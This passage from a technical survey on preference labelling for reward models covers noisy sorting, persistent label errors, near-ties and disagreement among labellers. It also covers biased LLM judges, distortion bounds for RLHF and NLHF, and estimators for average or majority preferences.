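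Gretta and Price's own method queries the median of the posterior, which is the even-split rule applied to probability. It updates as if every answer had the highest error rate the tolerance allows, even though many answers are more reliable. They prove that a small share of the positions it queries are good enough, and a short second search finds one of them. The guarantee therefore doesn't depend on the answer model being exactly right. In their experiments, the method needed fewer labels than plain repetition for lists of at least 1,000 items, and 2.3 times fewer for a billion items.

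### Sorting a whole list with noisy labels

Repeating every comparison in a standard sorting algorithm takes a number of labels proportional to $n(\log n)^2$. In 1994, Feige, Raghavan, Peleg and Upfal removed one factor of $\log n$ by using a noisy search that can go back and correct itself. Gu and Xu then found the exact leading term. For large $n$, sorting with a vanishing chance of error takes

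$$\left(\frac{1}{I(\varepsilon)}+\frac{1}{(1-2\varepsilon)\log_2\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}}\right) n\log_2 n$$

labels, and no method can do better by more than a vanishing fraction.

The first term in the brackets comes from the comparisons needed to acquire the information in a ranking, and the second from those needed to check neighbours. Only a direct comparison can settle the order of two neighbours, and because there are $n-1$ such pairs, the chance of error on each must be below about $1/n$. Gu and Xu's method first sorts a small sample of the items, uses noisy search to place the others between them, and then sorts each short stretch more carefully. Pure insertion sort would need twice as many comparisons to check neighbours.

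The bracketed factor is 2.28 at an error rate of 10 percent, 6.56 at 25 percent and 173 at 45 percent. The theorem assumes the same error rate for every pair. If some neighbours are nearly tied, their error rate approaches 50 percent and the number of comparisons needed to find the exact order grows without limit.

*Sorting from Counterexamples* (Alon, Moran and Moran, 2026) gives another guarantee, which needs no assumption about when errors occur. A program proposes a complete ranking, and a person replies by pointing to a pair in the wrong order. Up to $k$ of these corrections may be false, at the worst possible moments, and the program isn't given $k$.

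Suppose first that the program only has to predict each pair separately, by weighted majority. Every correction halves the weight of the rankings that agreed with the prediction, which made up at least half the total, so the total falls to at most 3/4 of its previous value. The true ranking loses half its weight only when a correction is false. After $T$ corrections,

$$2^{-k}\le n!\left(\tfrac34\right)^T .$$

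For eight responses, this limits the number of corrections to about $37+2.4k$, so each false one costs between two and three more.

Majority predictions can form a cycle, however, and a program that must propose a consistent ranking needs more corrections. Alon and colleagues prove that the number it needs is proportional to $n\log n+nk$. The factor $n$ comes from a cycle of $n$ preferences. Every ranking contradicts at least one preference in the cycle, so a dishonest person can always point to one that the proposed ranking contradicts.

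### Errors that repeat

Repeating a comparison does not help when the noise is persistent. A labeller who overlooks a factual error in a response may overlook it every time, and a language-model judge run without sampling randomness will usually give the same answer again. *Noisy sorting without resampling* (Braverman and Mossel, 2007) analyses the case where each pair gets only one answer, which is right with probability at least $\tfrac12+\gamma$.

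In this case the exact ranking may be impossible to recover even with a label on every pair. If the label is wrong for two responses that are adjacent in the true ranking, swapping them gives a ranking that fits the labels better. The true ranking can therefore fit best only if the labels on all adjacent pairs are correct. With eight responses, an error rate of 25 percent and all rankings equally likely beforehand, the chance that all seven of those labels are correct is $0.75^7$, or 13 percent, so no method can find the exact ranking more often than that. Buying more votes from the same source doesn't raise this limit.

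An approximate ranking is still possible. Braverman and Mossel show that the ranking with the fewest contradicted labels is very probably close to the true one. The items' displacements add up to at most a constant times $n$, and no item is more than a constant times $\log n$ places from its true position. A constant times $n\log n$ well-chosen labels are enough to find such a ranking. But at an error rate of 25 percent, the constant in their proof for the largest displacement is in the millions, so the bound exceeds the length of any list a developer would use and rules nothing out.

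Their computing time is also impractical. It grows as $n$ raised to a power proportional to $\gamma^{-4}$, and $\gamma^{-4}$ is 256 at this error rate. *An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults* (Penna, 2025) gives a method with the same kind of accuracy that runs in time proportional to $n\log n$ when the error rate is below 25 percent. No method can improve on either kind of displacement by more than a constant factor.

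These results require that errors on different pairs aren't all biased in the same direction. Braverman and Mossel note that the errors needn't be fully independent, as long as each answer is more likely right than wrong given the other answers. A shared bias breaks this condition. If every labeller prefers longer responses, each label comparing a short, good response with a long, poor one will probably be wrong, and the labels will consistently support the wrong ranking.

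Golovin and colleagues handle noise by giving each candidate several copies, one for each set of answers that errors could produce. In their simplest example, exactly one answer is wrong, and the right candidate can still be identified if any two candidates differ on at least three answers. Rankings don't meet this condition, because swapping two neighbours changes the answer on only one pair. The even-split rule also wastes labels on separating copies of the same ranking, which amounts to finding out which answer was wrong. Golovin and colleagues' alternative, EC², separates only copies of different candidates and allows for correlated errors.

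### Do even splits still exist?

The balance theorems from order theory assume that every remaining ranking is equally likely, which is no longer true under soft updating. Suppose labellers have compared all 28 pairs of eight responses once, with an error rate of 25 percent, and every label happens to agree with one ranking. That ranking has a posterior probability of only 7 percent, and 8.7 of the original 15.3 bits of entropy remain. Swapping two neighbours in the ranking contradicts one more label, so each neighbouring pair has a split of exactly 1/4, and pairs further apart have smaller splits. The best split is therefore below 1/3, as it is for the set of adjacent swaps described earlier.

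At this error rate, the uneven split loses little information: a comparison with a 1/4 split still provides 0.143 bits, against 0.189 for an even split. But the example shows that a posterior over rankings is not guaranteed to have a comparison with a split of at least 1/3, or even 0.2764.

A weaker guarantee survives for a posterior over rewards. None of the works cited so far states it in this form, but a short derivation from their results is enough. Start with a prior density $\pi(r)$ over the rewards whose logarithm is concave, such as a Gaussian. After Bradley–Terry labels with winners $w_i$ and losers $l_i$, the logarithm of the posterior density is, up to a constant,

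$$\log \pi(r)+\sum_i \log\sigma\big(r_{w_i}-r_{l_i}\big).$$

The function $\log\sigma(z)=-\log(1+e^{-z})$ is concave because its slope, $\sigma(-z)$, falls as $z$ rises. A sum of concave functions is concave, so the posterior is log-concave no matter how many labels we collect or how many of them are wrong.

Any half-space containing the mean of a log-concave distribution has probability at least $1/e$, by Branko Grünbaum's inequality in the general form that Alon and colleagues use. The reward vectors that put $x$ at or above $y$ form a half-space, and so do those that put $y$ at or above $x$. If $x$ and $y$ have equal mean rewards, the mean of the distribution lies in both half-spaces. Each order therefore has probability at least $1/e$, so the pair has a split of at least $1/e$, or about 0.368.

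If the mean rewards differ, the reasoning that Aires and colleagues apply to positions in a ranking gives a split of at least $1/e - d/\sigma$, where $d$ is the gap between the means and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the reward difference. The derivation also covers rewards that are weighted sums of fixed features, with a log-concave prior on the weights.

It doesn't show that a balanced pair exists. In order theory, $n$ mean positions must fit between 1 and $n$, so two of them must be close together until the ranking is complete, but mean rewards can be any distance apart. Suppose 100 responses have independent Gaussian rewards of equal variance, with means spaced so that each neighbouring pair has a 10 percent chance of being in the wrong order. The most balanced pair then has a 90/10 split, even though about ten neighbouring pairs are probably in the wrong order.

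The guarantee also depends on the form of the update. Multiplying the weight of contradicted rankings by a fixed factor creates a step in the density, so the density is not log-concave. Alon and colleagues avoid the step by using a penalty that grows gradually with the size of the contradiction. A neural network whose features change during training also lacks the guarantee, because its rewards are not linear in its parameters. So does a prior that puts its weight on a few separate candidates, like the six reward functions used to compare measures of ambiguity at the start.

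### Near-ties

A split of $1/e$ or even 1/2 is also a poor guide to how much information a label provides. If the posterior for a reward gap is Gaussian with mean zero, the split is exactly 1/2, but a label provides about 0.48 bits when the standard deviation is 3 and only 0.002 bits when it is 0.1.

A few labels settle a pair with a clear winner, so the pairs still undecided after labelling tend to be near-ties, whose votes split almost equally between the two responses. The table gives the lead at which voting can stop early with 95 percent certainty, and an upper bound on the average number of votes.

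| Reward gap | Chance of preferring the better response | Lead needed | Average votes, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 2 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 73% | 3 | 6.5 |
| 0.2 | 55% | 15 | 150 |
| 0.02 | 50.5% | 148 | 14,800 |

When the gap is small, settling a pair takes about 6/gap² votes, so halving the gap quadruples the cost. At $0.50 to $1 per label, settling one pair with a gap of 0.02 could cost $7,400 to $14,800.

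The selection rules respond differently to near-ties. The table compares them on three pairs that share no features, with Gaussian uncertainty about each reward gap. The design score, $p(1-p)$ times the variance of the estimated gap, determines how much one more label improves a D-optimal design. The last column applies Zhao and Jun's greedy rule, which subtracts the estimated gap from the half-width of its 95 percent confidence interval.

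| Estimated gap and standard error | Split | Information gain | Design score | Greedy rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ± 0.1 (measured near-tie) | 0.50 | 0.002 bits | 0.003 | 0.20 |
| 1 ± 1 (winner uncertain) | 0.16 | 0.12 bits | 0.20 | 0.96 |
| 4 ± 1.5 (winner clear, size uncertain) | 0.004 | 0.05 bits | 0.04 | −1.06 |

Only the even-split rule chooses the near-tie, and information gain ranks it last. Bıyık and colleagues also offer labellers an "About Equal" answer. For a near-tie, this lets them answer accurately instead of having to guess, and their answer indicates that the gap is small.

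The D-optimal rule stops selecting the near-tie because previous labels have already measured the gap precisely, and it would do so even if the winner were still unknown. It doesn't avoid noise itself, since $p(1-p)$ is highest at a tie. Before those labels arrived, the same pair could have been an excellent choice under either the D-optimal rule or information gain.

Zhao and Jun's rule also chooses the uncertain pair first, but it returns to the near-tie once the other winners are clear, because the near-tie's interval still includes zero. Suppose that, in their example with unrelated pairs, 99 pairs have a gap of 1 and the last has a gap of 0.02. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the rule assigns about 2,500 of the 2,600 labels to the last pair unless the developer sets a minimum gap.

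## What happens when labellers disagree?

The guarantees so far assume that there is one correct ranking or reward function, and that labels measure it with some error. Collecting more labels averages out independent errors, but not disagreement that comes from labellers having different preferences. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer response A to response B, 40 percent prefer B, and nobody makes a mistake. Labels from 100 people will put A's share within about ten points of 60 percent, and labels from 10,000 people will put it within one point, but more labels won't move the share towards 100 percent. A program that treats the labels as noisy measurements of one preference will still assign a probability close to 1 to A being better, and the early-stopping rule from the previous section will end the voting.

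### How often labellers agree

For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports. Any two experts chose the same report 71.4 percent of the time. They agreed more on reports about law and science than on reports about the arts and daily life.

That figure fits two explanations equally well: the experts all share one preference but make mistakes on 17 percent of labels, or they make no mistakes and 17 percent of them prefer the other report in each pair. More labels would reveal the shared preference in the first case, but the disagreement would remain in the second. To tell the cases apart, a developer has to ask the same person the same question again.

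*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports such a test. Ten people returned after three days and judged 75 pairs of chatbot responses again, without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 68 percent of cases, rising to 74 percent where they had first called one response much better and falling to 59 percent where they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, and some of the mismatches may be changes to "about the same", which the scale allowed. But these people matched their own earlier choices no more often than the experts matched each other, so a good part of the apparent disagreement is probably error.

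Agreement is lower on more personal material. In *AttuneBench* (2026), which concerns emotional intelligence in conversation, two raters picked the same winner 57.6 percent of the time; random picks would match 50 percent of the time. In *SocialArena* (2026), three annotators chose from four possible answers. They all agreed on 39 percent of items and split two to one on 53 percent. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people scored each conversation turn, and all five agreed on about a quarter of the turns.

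### Three groups and a cycle

Suppose three groups of equal size rank three responses, the first as ABC, the second as BCA and the third as CAB. Two groups prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each labeller is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle. More labels only confirm this cycle. If the cycle were instead among the rankings that one person might still hold, more labels could remove it by ruling out some of those rankings.

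An efficient sorting method shows two of the pairs, takes the majority answer on each, and infers the third.

| Pairs shown | Resulting ranking | Inferred answer | Actual majority on that pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B and B–C | ABC | A above C | C, two to one |
| B–C and C–A | BCA | B above A | A, two to one |
| C–A and A–B | CAB | C above B | B, two to one |

Suppose labellers disagree in a way that makes their combined preferences cyclic, so that they prefer response A to B, B to C, and C to A. If we assume preferences are transitive, any two of these labels imply the answer to the third comparison, so the third label seems redundant. But if we skip it, the ranking depends entirely on which two pairs were labelled first, and we miss the only label that could have revealed the cycle.

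A Bradley–Terry fit has the same weakness. If labellers compare only A with B and B with C, each two-to-one majority gives a reward gap of $\log 2$. The gaps add up to $2\log 2$ between A and C, so the model predicts that 80 percent of labellers prefer A to C, but only 33 percent do. If labellers see all three pairs equally often, the model gives the responses equal rewards and predicts a tie for every pair.

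### Why the fitted reward depends on the pairs shown

This can happen without a cycle. Suppose 60 percent of labellers give A, B and C rewards of 4, 2 and 0, while the other 40 percent give them −2, 2 and 0. Each labeller follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Across all labellers, A beats B in 54 percent of labels, A beats C in 64 percent, and B beats C in 88 percent. The majorities are consistent and produce the ranking ABC.

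No single set of rewards can reproduce these three percentages. B's record against C implies a reward gap of 2.00, and A's implies a gap of 0.56, so B should beat A easily, but B narrowly loses to A in direct comparisons. The table shows what a Bradley–Terry model learns from unlimited labels, with C's reward fixed at zero.

| Share of labels on A–B, A–C and B–C | Reward of A | Reward of B | Best response |
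|---|---|---|---|
| 0%, 50%, 50% | 0.56 | 2.00 | B |
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 1.02 | 1.28 | B |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 1.19 | 1.11 | A |
| 50%, 0%, 50% | 2.14 | 2.00 | A |

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove the general result behind the table. With enough data, training finds the rewards that minimise

$$\sum_{\text{pairs}} w_{yy'}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{yy'}\,\big\|\,\sigma(r_y-r_{y'})\big),$$

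where $w_{yy'}$ is the share of labels spent on a pair, $p_{yy'}$ is the true share of labels that favour $y$, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the prediction is from that share. If some reward function fits every pair exactly, it minimises the sum whatever the weights are. If none does, the weights decide which pairs the model gets wrong.

Selection rules set those weights. The even-split rule would concentrate on the pair A and B, whose labels are closest to 50 percent, and A ranks first once that pair receives more than 63 percent of the labels. If the developer divides the same budget equally among the pairs, B ranks first. Buying more labels under the same rule won't change either result, because neither is a sampling error. Where the selection rule allows reweighting, the developer can imitate any other mix of pairs, but still has to choose which one.

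A good Bradley–Terry fit doesn't prove that labellers agree either. Pukdee and colleagues show that the model fits exactly whenever one source produces the winning responses to a prompt and another independently produces the losing ones. The reward then measures how much more likely the first source was than the second to produce a given response. This may explain why Melikidze and colleagues got such a poor reward model when they always labelled a large model's response as better than a small model's.

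### AI judges whose biases stop cancelling

Developers who buy labels from language models also have to deal with disagreement between the judge and people. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, show how selection can make it worse. Suppose a judge favours long responses ten percentage points too often on coding prompts and ten points too rarely on chat prompts. In a pool with equal numbers of both, the two biases cancel. If a selection rule takes 80 percent of its pairs from coding prompts, a six-point bias towards length remains. In general,

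$$b_{\text{selected}} = b_{\text{pool}} + \mathbb{E}_{\text{pool}}\big[(\omega-1)\,\delta\, X\big].$$

Here $b$ is the net push on the reward weights, $\delta$ is the judge's probability of preferring the first response minus the probability that people prefer it, and $X$ is the difference in features between the two responses. $\omega$ is how often the rule shows a pair divided by how often random choice would. A developer who checked the judge on random pairs would not notice the bias.

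Du and colleagues therefore estimate the bias and the human reward together, from many judge labels and a few human ones. They model the judge's choices as Bradley–Terry with an added bias term, $\sigma(X^\top\theta+W^\top a)$, where $W$ describes the features that trigger the bias. The information that remains about the human reward is

$$I_{\text{eff}} = A - C D^{-1} C^\top,$$

where $A$ is the Fisher information about the reward if the bias were known, $D$ is the information about the bias, and $C$ measures how far the two overlap. With one feature of each kind and no human labels, this reduces to $A(1-\rho^2)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between them over the selected pairs. At a correlation of 0.9, only 19 percent of the apparent information is about what people prefer. Their design minimises $\tfrac12\operatorname{tr}(G\,I_{\text{eff}}^{-1})$, with $G$ weighting each error by its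 effect on the trained policy.

Tests of the design used archived Chatbot Arena comparisons, with 17 judges, budgets of 32 to 512 human labels, and 256 to 1,024 judge labels. The bias was then estimated by the same method for all the selection rules in the table.

| Selection rule | Policy loss (thousandths) | Accuracy on human labels |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 8.86 | 57.82% |
| Entropy | 13.42 | 57.10% |
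| Random | 4.88 | 58.22% |
| Policy-weighted, ignoring overlap with bias | 2.81 | 58.21% |
| D-optimal | 2.45 | 58.19% |
| Policy-weighted, adjusted for bias | 1.99 | 58.27% |

Adjusting for bias made the policy loss 29 percent lower than with the same design unadjusted, and 19 percent lower than with D-optimal selection. The entropy rule, which presumably shows the pairs whose labels are hardest to predict, left the model worse than it was before any new labels. Accuracy barely differed between random choice and the best design. The policy loss is an indirect measure, because Du and colleagues calculated it against a reward model fitted to earlier human labels.

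For large samples, the method's policy loss provably matches a lower bound that applies to every estimator, as long as $W$ captures the judge's bias correctly. Learning $W$ from historical data adds to the loss, but by less as the data grow. In a simulation with 960 judge labels, the adjusted design did worse than the unadjusted one when historical data were scarce, about the same with 960 historical examples, and better with 1,920. The Chatbot Arena test used 8,575 comparisons with both human and judge labels to learn the bias, and the budgets above don't include those comparisons. The guarantee also assumes that the human population has a single reward function, so it covers disagreement between people and a judge but not among people.

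### What one label per person cannot recover

In the example with two groups, A wins the majority vote, but B has the higher average reward (2 against 1.6) because the smaller group dislikes A more strongly than the larger group likes it. A single label from each person cannot reveal this. The labels would look the same if everyone slightly preferred A, with a 54 percent chance of choosing it over B, but A would then have the higher average reward.

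Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much this can cost. They scale each person's rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and let $\beta$ be the Bradley–Terry gap between the two extremes. A method's distortion is the best achievable average reward divided by the average reward the method achieves, in the worst case. They prove that if each person gives one label, no method can guarantee a distortion below

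$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}.$$

If people choose their favourite possible response over their least favourite one 99 percent of the time, $\beta$ is about 4.6 and the bound is 2.34. In a population like the one used in the proof, 10 percent of people give response A a reward of 1 and every other response 0. The remaining 90 percent give A a reward of 0 and every other response about 0.047. People then split 50–50 on every pair, so the labels don't distinguish A from the other responses, although its average reward is 2.34 times as high as any other's.

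Ordinary RLHF has weaker guarantees. Its distortion is at most the square of that bound, about 5.5 in this case, if there is no penalty for drifting from the starting model and the two responses in each pair are drawn independently. With a limit on drift, the distortion can grow exponentially in $\beta$. Gölz and colleagues prove this using a pair that labellers rarely see. No rewards fit all the vote shares, so training fits the rare pair less accurately, and the limit on drift then restricts the policy to those two responses.

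If the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently, RLHF's distortion has no upper bound. Most active selection rules choose responses jointly, so they have no guarantee of bounded distortion, although this doesn't mean they do badly in practice. Gölz and colleagues raise the same concern about Chatbot Arena's rankings, because the site shows new and highly ranked models more often.

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) keeps its guarantee. It uses the vote shares directly to look for a policy that wins at least half the votes, on average, against any other policy within the same drift limit. Its distortion equals the lower bound under any fixed distribution of pairs that gives each pair some chance of appearing. But NLHF doesn't produce a reward model, so it doesn't help a developer who needs scores for filtering or ranking.

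### How many labels from the same person

Asking the same person about the same pair several times shows how strong the preference is. Aiyer and Shao work out how many repetitions this takes. Their setup draws a person and a task at random, picks two language models, and collects $d$ independent labels on that pair. The aim is to rank the language models by average reward, where the smallest difference between any two averages is $\Delta$.

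The obvious method estimates each person's gap by maximum likelihood within the allowed range, then averages the estimates. It can need a number of repetitions proportional to $1/\Delta^2$, because the estimate for someone with the largest allowed gap can be too low but never too high. This bias shrinks no faster than $1/\sqrt d$, however many people take part.

A better method needs a number proportional to $\log(1/\Delta)$. If $p$ is a person's chance of preferring the first model, the reward gap is, up to a constant,

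$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{p^k-(1-p)^k}{k}.$$

The term $p^k$ is the chance that the first model wins $k$ times in a row, so $d$ labels are enough to estimate the first $d$ terms without bias. A person who chose the first model $w$ times out of $d$ contributes $H_w-H_{d-w}$, where $H_k=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1k$. The omitted terms shrink exponentially with $d$.

Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can improve on this logarithmic growth. With $d$ labels per person, the data depend only on the population averages of $p, p^2, \dots, p^d$, and two populations can share all of these but have opposite rankings by average reward. In the two-group example, it takes twelve labels per person on A and B for the harmonic formula to rank B above A.

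Few people would judge the same pair twelve times. Aiyer and Shao's third method randomises the number of repetitions, so most people give only a few labels, and gives the rare long runs more weight. The average number of labels per person and task stays constant as $\Delta$ shrinks, and was between 1 and 2.24 in one set of simulations. The number of people still has to grow roughly as $1/\Delta^2$.

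The assumption that repeated labels are independent is harder to satisfy. Someone who remembers an earlier answer will probably repeat it, and the formula will then make a mild preference look extreme. Persistent errors have the same effect. Spacing out the repetitions, as in the test after three days, should help but would be slow for a six-week labelling contract.

### When the majority matches the average

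One label per person is enough if preferences are symmetric, meaning that for every person whose rewards differ from the average in one direction, another person's differ equally in the opposite direction. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) prove in *The Sign Estimator* that, under this condition, the majority on every pair prefers the response with the higher average reward. Many standard economic models of varied preferences satisfy the condition, including those with Gaussian variation. The two-group example doesn't, because the average gap between A and B is −0.4 and the groups' own gaps, 2 and −4, are unequal distances from it.

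Ordinary reward-model training can get the average preference wrong even when preferences are symmetric. Aouad and colleagues show that, with Gaussian features, it recovers a weighted average of people's preferences, weighting each person by the average variance of their answers. People with firm preferences count for less because their answers are more predictable.

An alternative, the sign estimator, looks for the reward function that agrees with as many labels as possible and ignores how confident each prediction is. Under symmetry, the average reward function is an optimal solution for any mix of pairs, so the target no longer depends on how often labellers see each pair. For rewards that are weighted sums of features, the error in the direction of the weights shrinks as $n^{-1/3}$, apart from logarithmic factors. This is slower than the usual $n^{-1/2}$, but the rate doesn't get worse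 as the number of features grows, unlike the rate for methods that try to recover the whole distribution of preferences. The proof requires some pairs with very similar features, so it wouldn't cover a selection rule that avoids such pairs. The estimator recovers the order of average rewards but not the size of the gaps between them.

Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated people, built from real survey answers, who judged pairs from the Anthropic helpfulness data. The true preferences were not exactly symmetric, but the estimator still reduced the angle between the estimated and true average weights from 63 to 41 degrees. It also reduced disagreement with the population's average preference from about 12 percent of pairs to 8 percent. Because GPT-4o-mini supplied the preferences, the test does not show how symmetric real labellers' preferences are.

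### Choosing labellers as well as pairs

If some labellers are more reliable than others, a developer can choose who answers each question. Liu and colleagues describe the usual model, in which labeller $j$ prefers the first response with probability $\sigma(\beta_j(r_1-r_2))$. In this model, all labellers share the reward $r$ and differ only in their sensitivity, $\beta_j$. When the two responses have nearly equal rewards, a labeller who is twice as sensitive provides four times as much information.

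*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) explicitly assumes that there is one correct reward and aims to converge on it. In simulations for *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023), a program that chose its labeller earned more reward than one assigned a labeller at random. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) uses a D-optimal design to choose the pair and the labeller together, and allows a labeller's reliability to vary by subject. With enough labels, its reward estimate is D-optimal.

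These methods all treat differences between labellers as differences in reliability, and they aim to estimate a single reward shared by the whole population. When preferences differ, someone who consistently holds a minority view looks unreliable, and the method will stop asking that person. The more efficiently it chooses labellers, the fewer people's preferences the reward model reflects. A developer could limit this by setting, before selection starts, how many labels come from each group.

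### Fitting several orderings

Another approach is to estimate several rankings and the share of choices that each accounts for. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, begin with a test of whether one ranking could be enough. Suppose choices come from a single set of rewards plus noise that affects every response alike. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. The two-group example fails this test, since A beats C in 64 percent of labels and B beats C in 88 percent. The test needs labels on all three pairs, including the one that an efficient sorting method would skip.

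Chawla and colleagues applied the test to repeated choices by seven language models and, in nearly all cases, rejected the hypothesis that a single ranking explained the choices. They then fitted a mixture of Bradley–Terry models, each with its own rewards. For human answers to the Moral Machine dilemmas, about whom a runaway car should hit, the mixture had the equivalent of 2.6 equally common rankings. They did not study people comparing chatbot responses.

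The method has no proven guarantee. On simulated data it recovered up to four rankings well, but was less accurate with five. These experiments had many items and comparisons, whereas three responses to one prompt give only three vote shares. Modelling two rankings of those responses would take five parameters, four for the reward gaps and one for the mixture, so the vote shares alone can't determine them. Shared features or several labels from each person could help. In Aouad and colleagues' simulations, dividing people into two groups improved on ordinary training, but three or five groups did worse than two, and the sign estimator did better than all of them.

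A mixture model describes the groups of labellers, but the developer still has to decide whether to average them, train a separate model for each, or protect the group that is worst off. Liu and colleagues regard this choice of target as the central statistical challenge.

### Asking many people about the same pair

The simplest remedy is to show each pair to a random sample of the people who will use the model. The vote share then estimates that population's preferences without a Bradley–Terry assumption. Getting within five percentage points of the true share takes about 400 people per pair. With only five people, the majority will prefer B 32 percent of the time even if 60 percent of the population prefers A.

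The aim is to find which response most of the population prefers in each pair. Collecting many labels per pair doesn't show how strongly people feel, and it can't resolve a cycle. At that precision each pair needs 400 labels, so 10,000 labels would cover only 25 pairs. A developer could collect this many labels only for a small audit set, use that set to look for cycles and run the test above, and pool labels across similar pairs everywhere else.

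### When one target is enough

A developer who releases one model for everyone has to settle on one policy, so some people will not get the response they prefer, however good the data are. The reward model therefore only has to represent the majority or the average, provided that certain conditions hold, which the developer can partly check.

The majority preference is a workable target if majority preferences don't form a cycle and the labellers resemble the users. The developer also has to check the important pairs directly, because a fitted Bradley–Terry model can reverse a majority preference, as it did with A and B. If everyone prefers the same response in a pair, that response wins by both the majority and the average.

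A developer who wants the average can use single labels if preferences are symmetric or if nobody's preferences are strong. If the gap between each person's favourite and least favourite responses is at most 1, meaning that they choose the favourite at most 73 percent of the time, Gölz and colleagues' bound on distortion is 1.08. If the gap is at most 2, the bound is 1.31. NLHF achieves these bounds, so there is little to gain from measuring the strength of preferences when they are weak. If preferences are strong and lopsided, the developer needs repeated labels from the same people.

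Neither target protects a minority by itself. In the two-group example, following the majority gives 40 percent of people the response they like least, and following the average avoids this only because the minority's dislike is strong enough to outweigh the majority's preference. Where that would be unacceptable, for example with medical or safety advice, the developer needs to record each labeller's group and check the reward model's predictions for each group separately.
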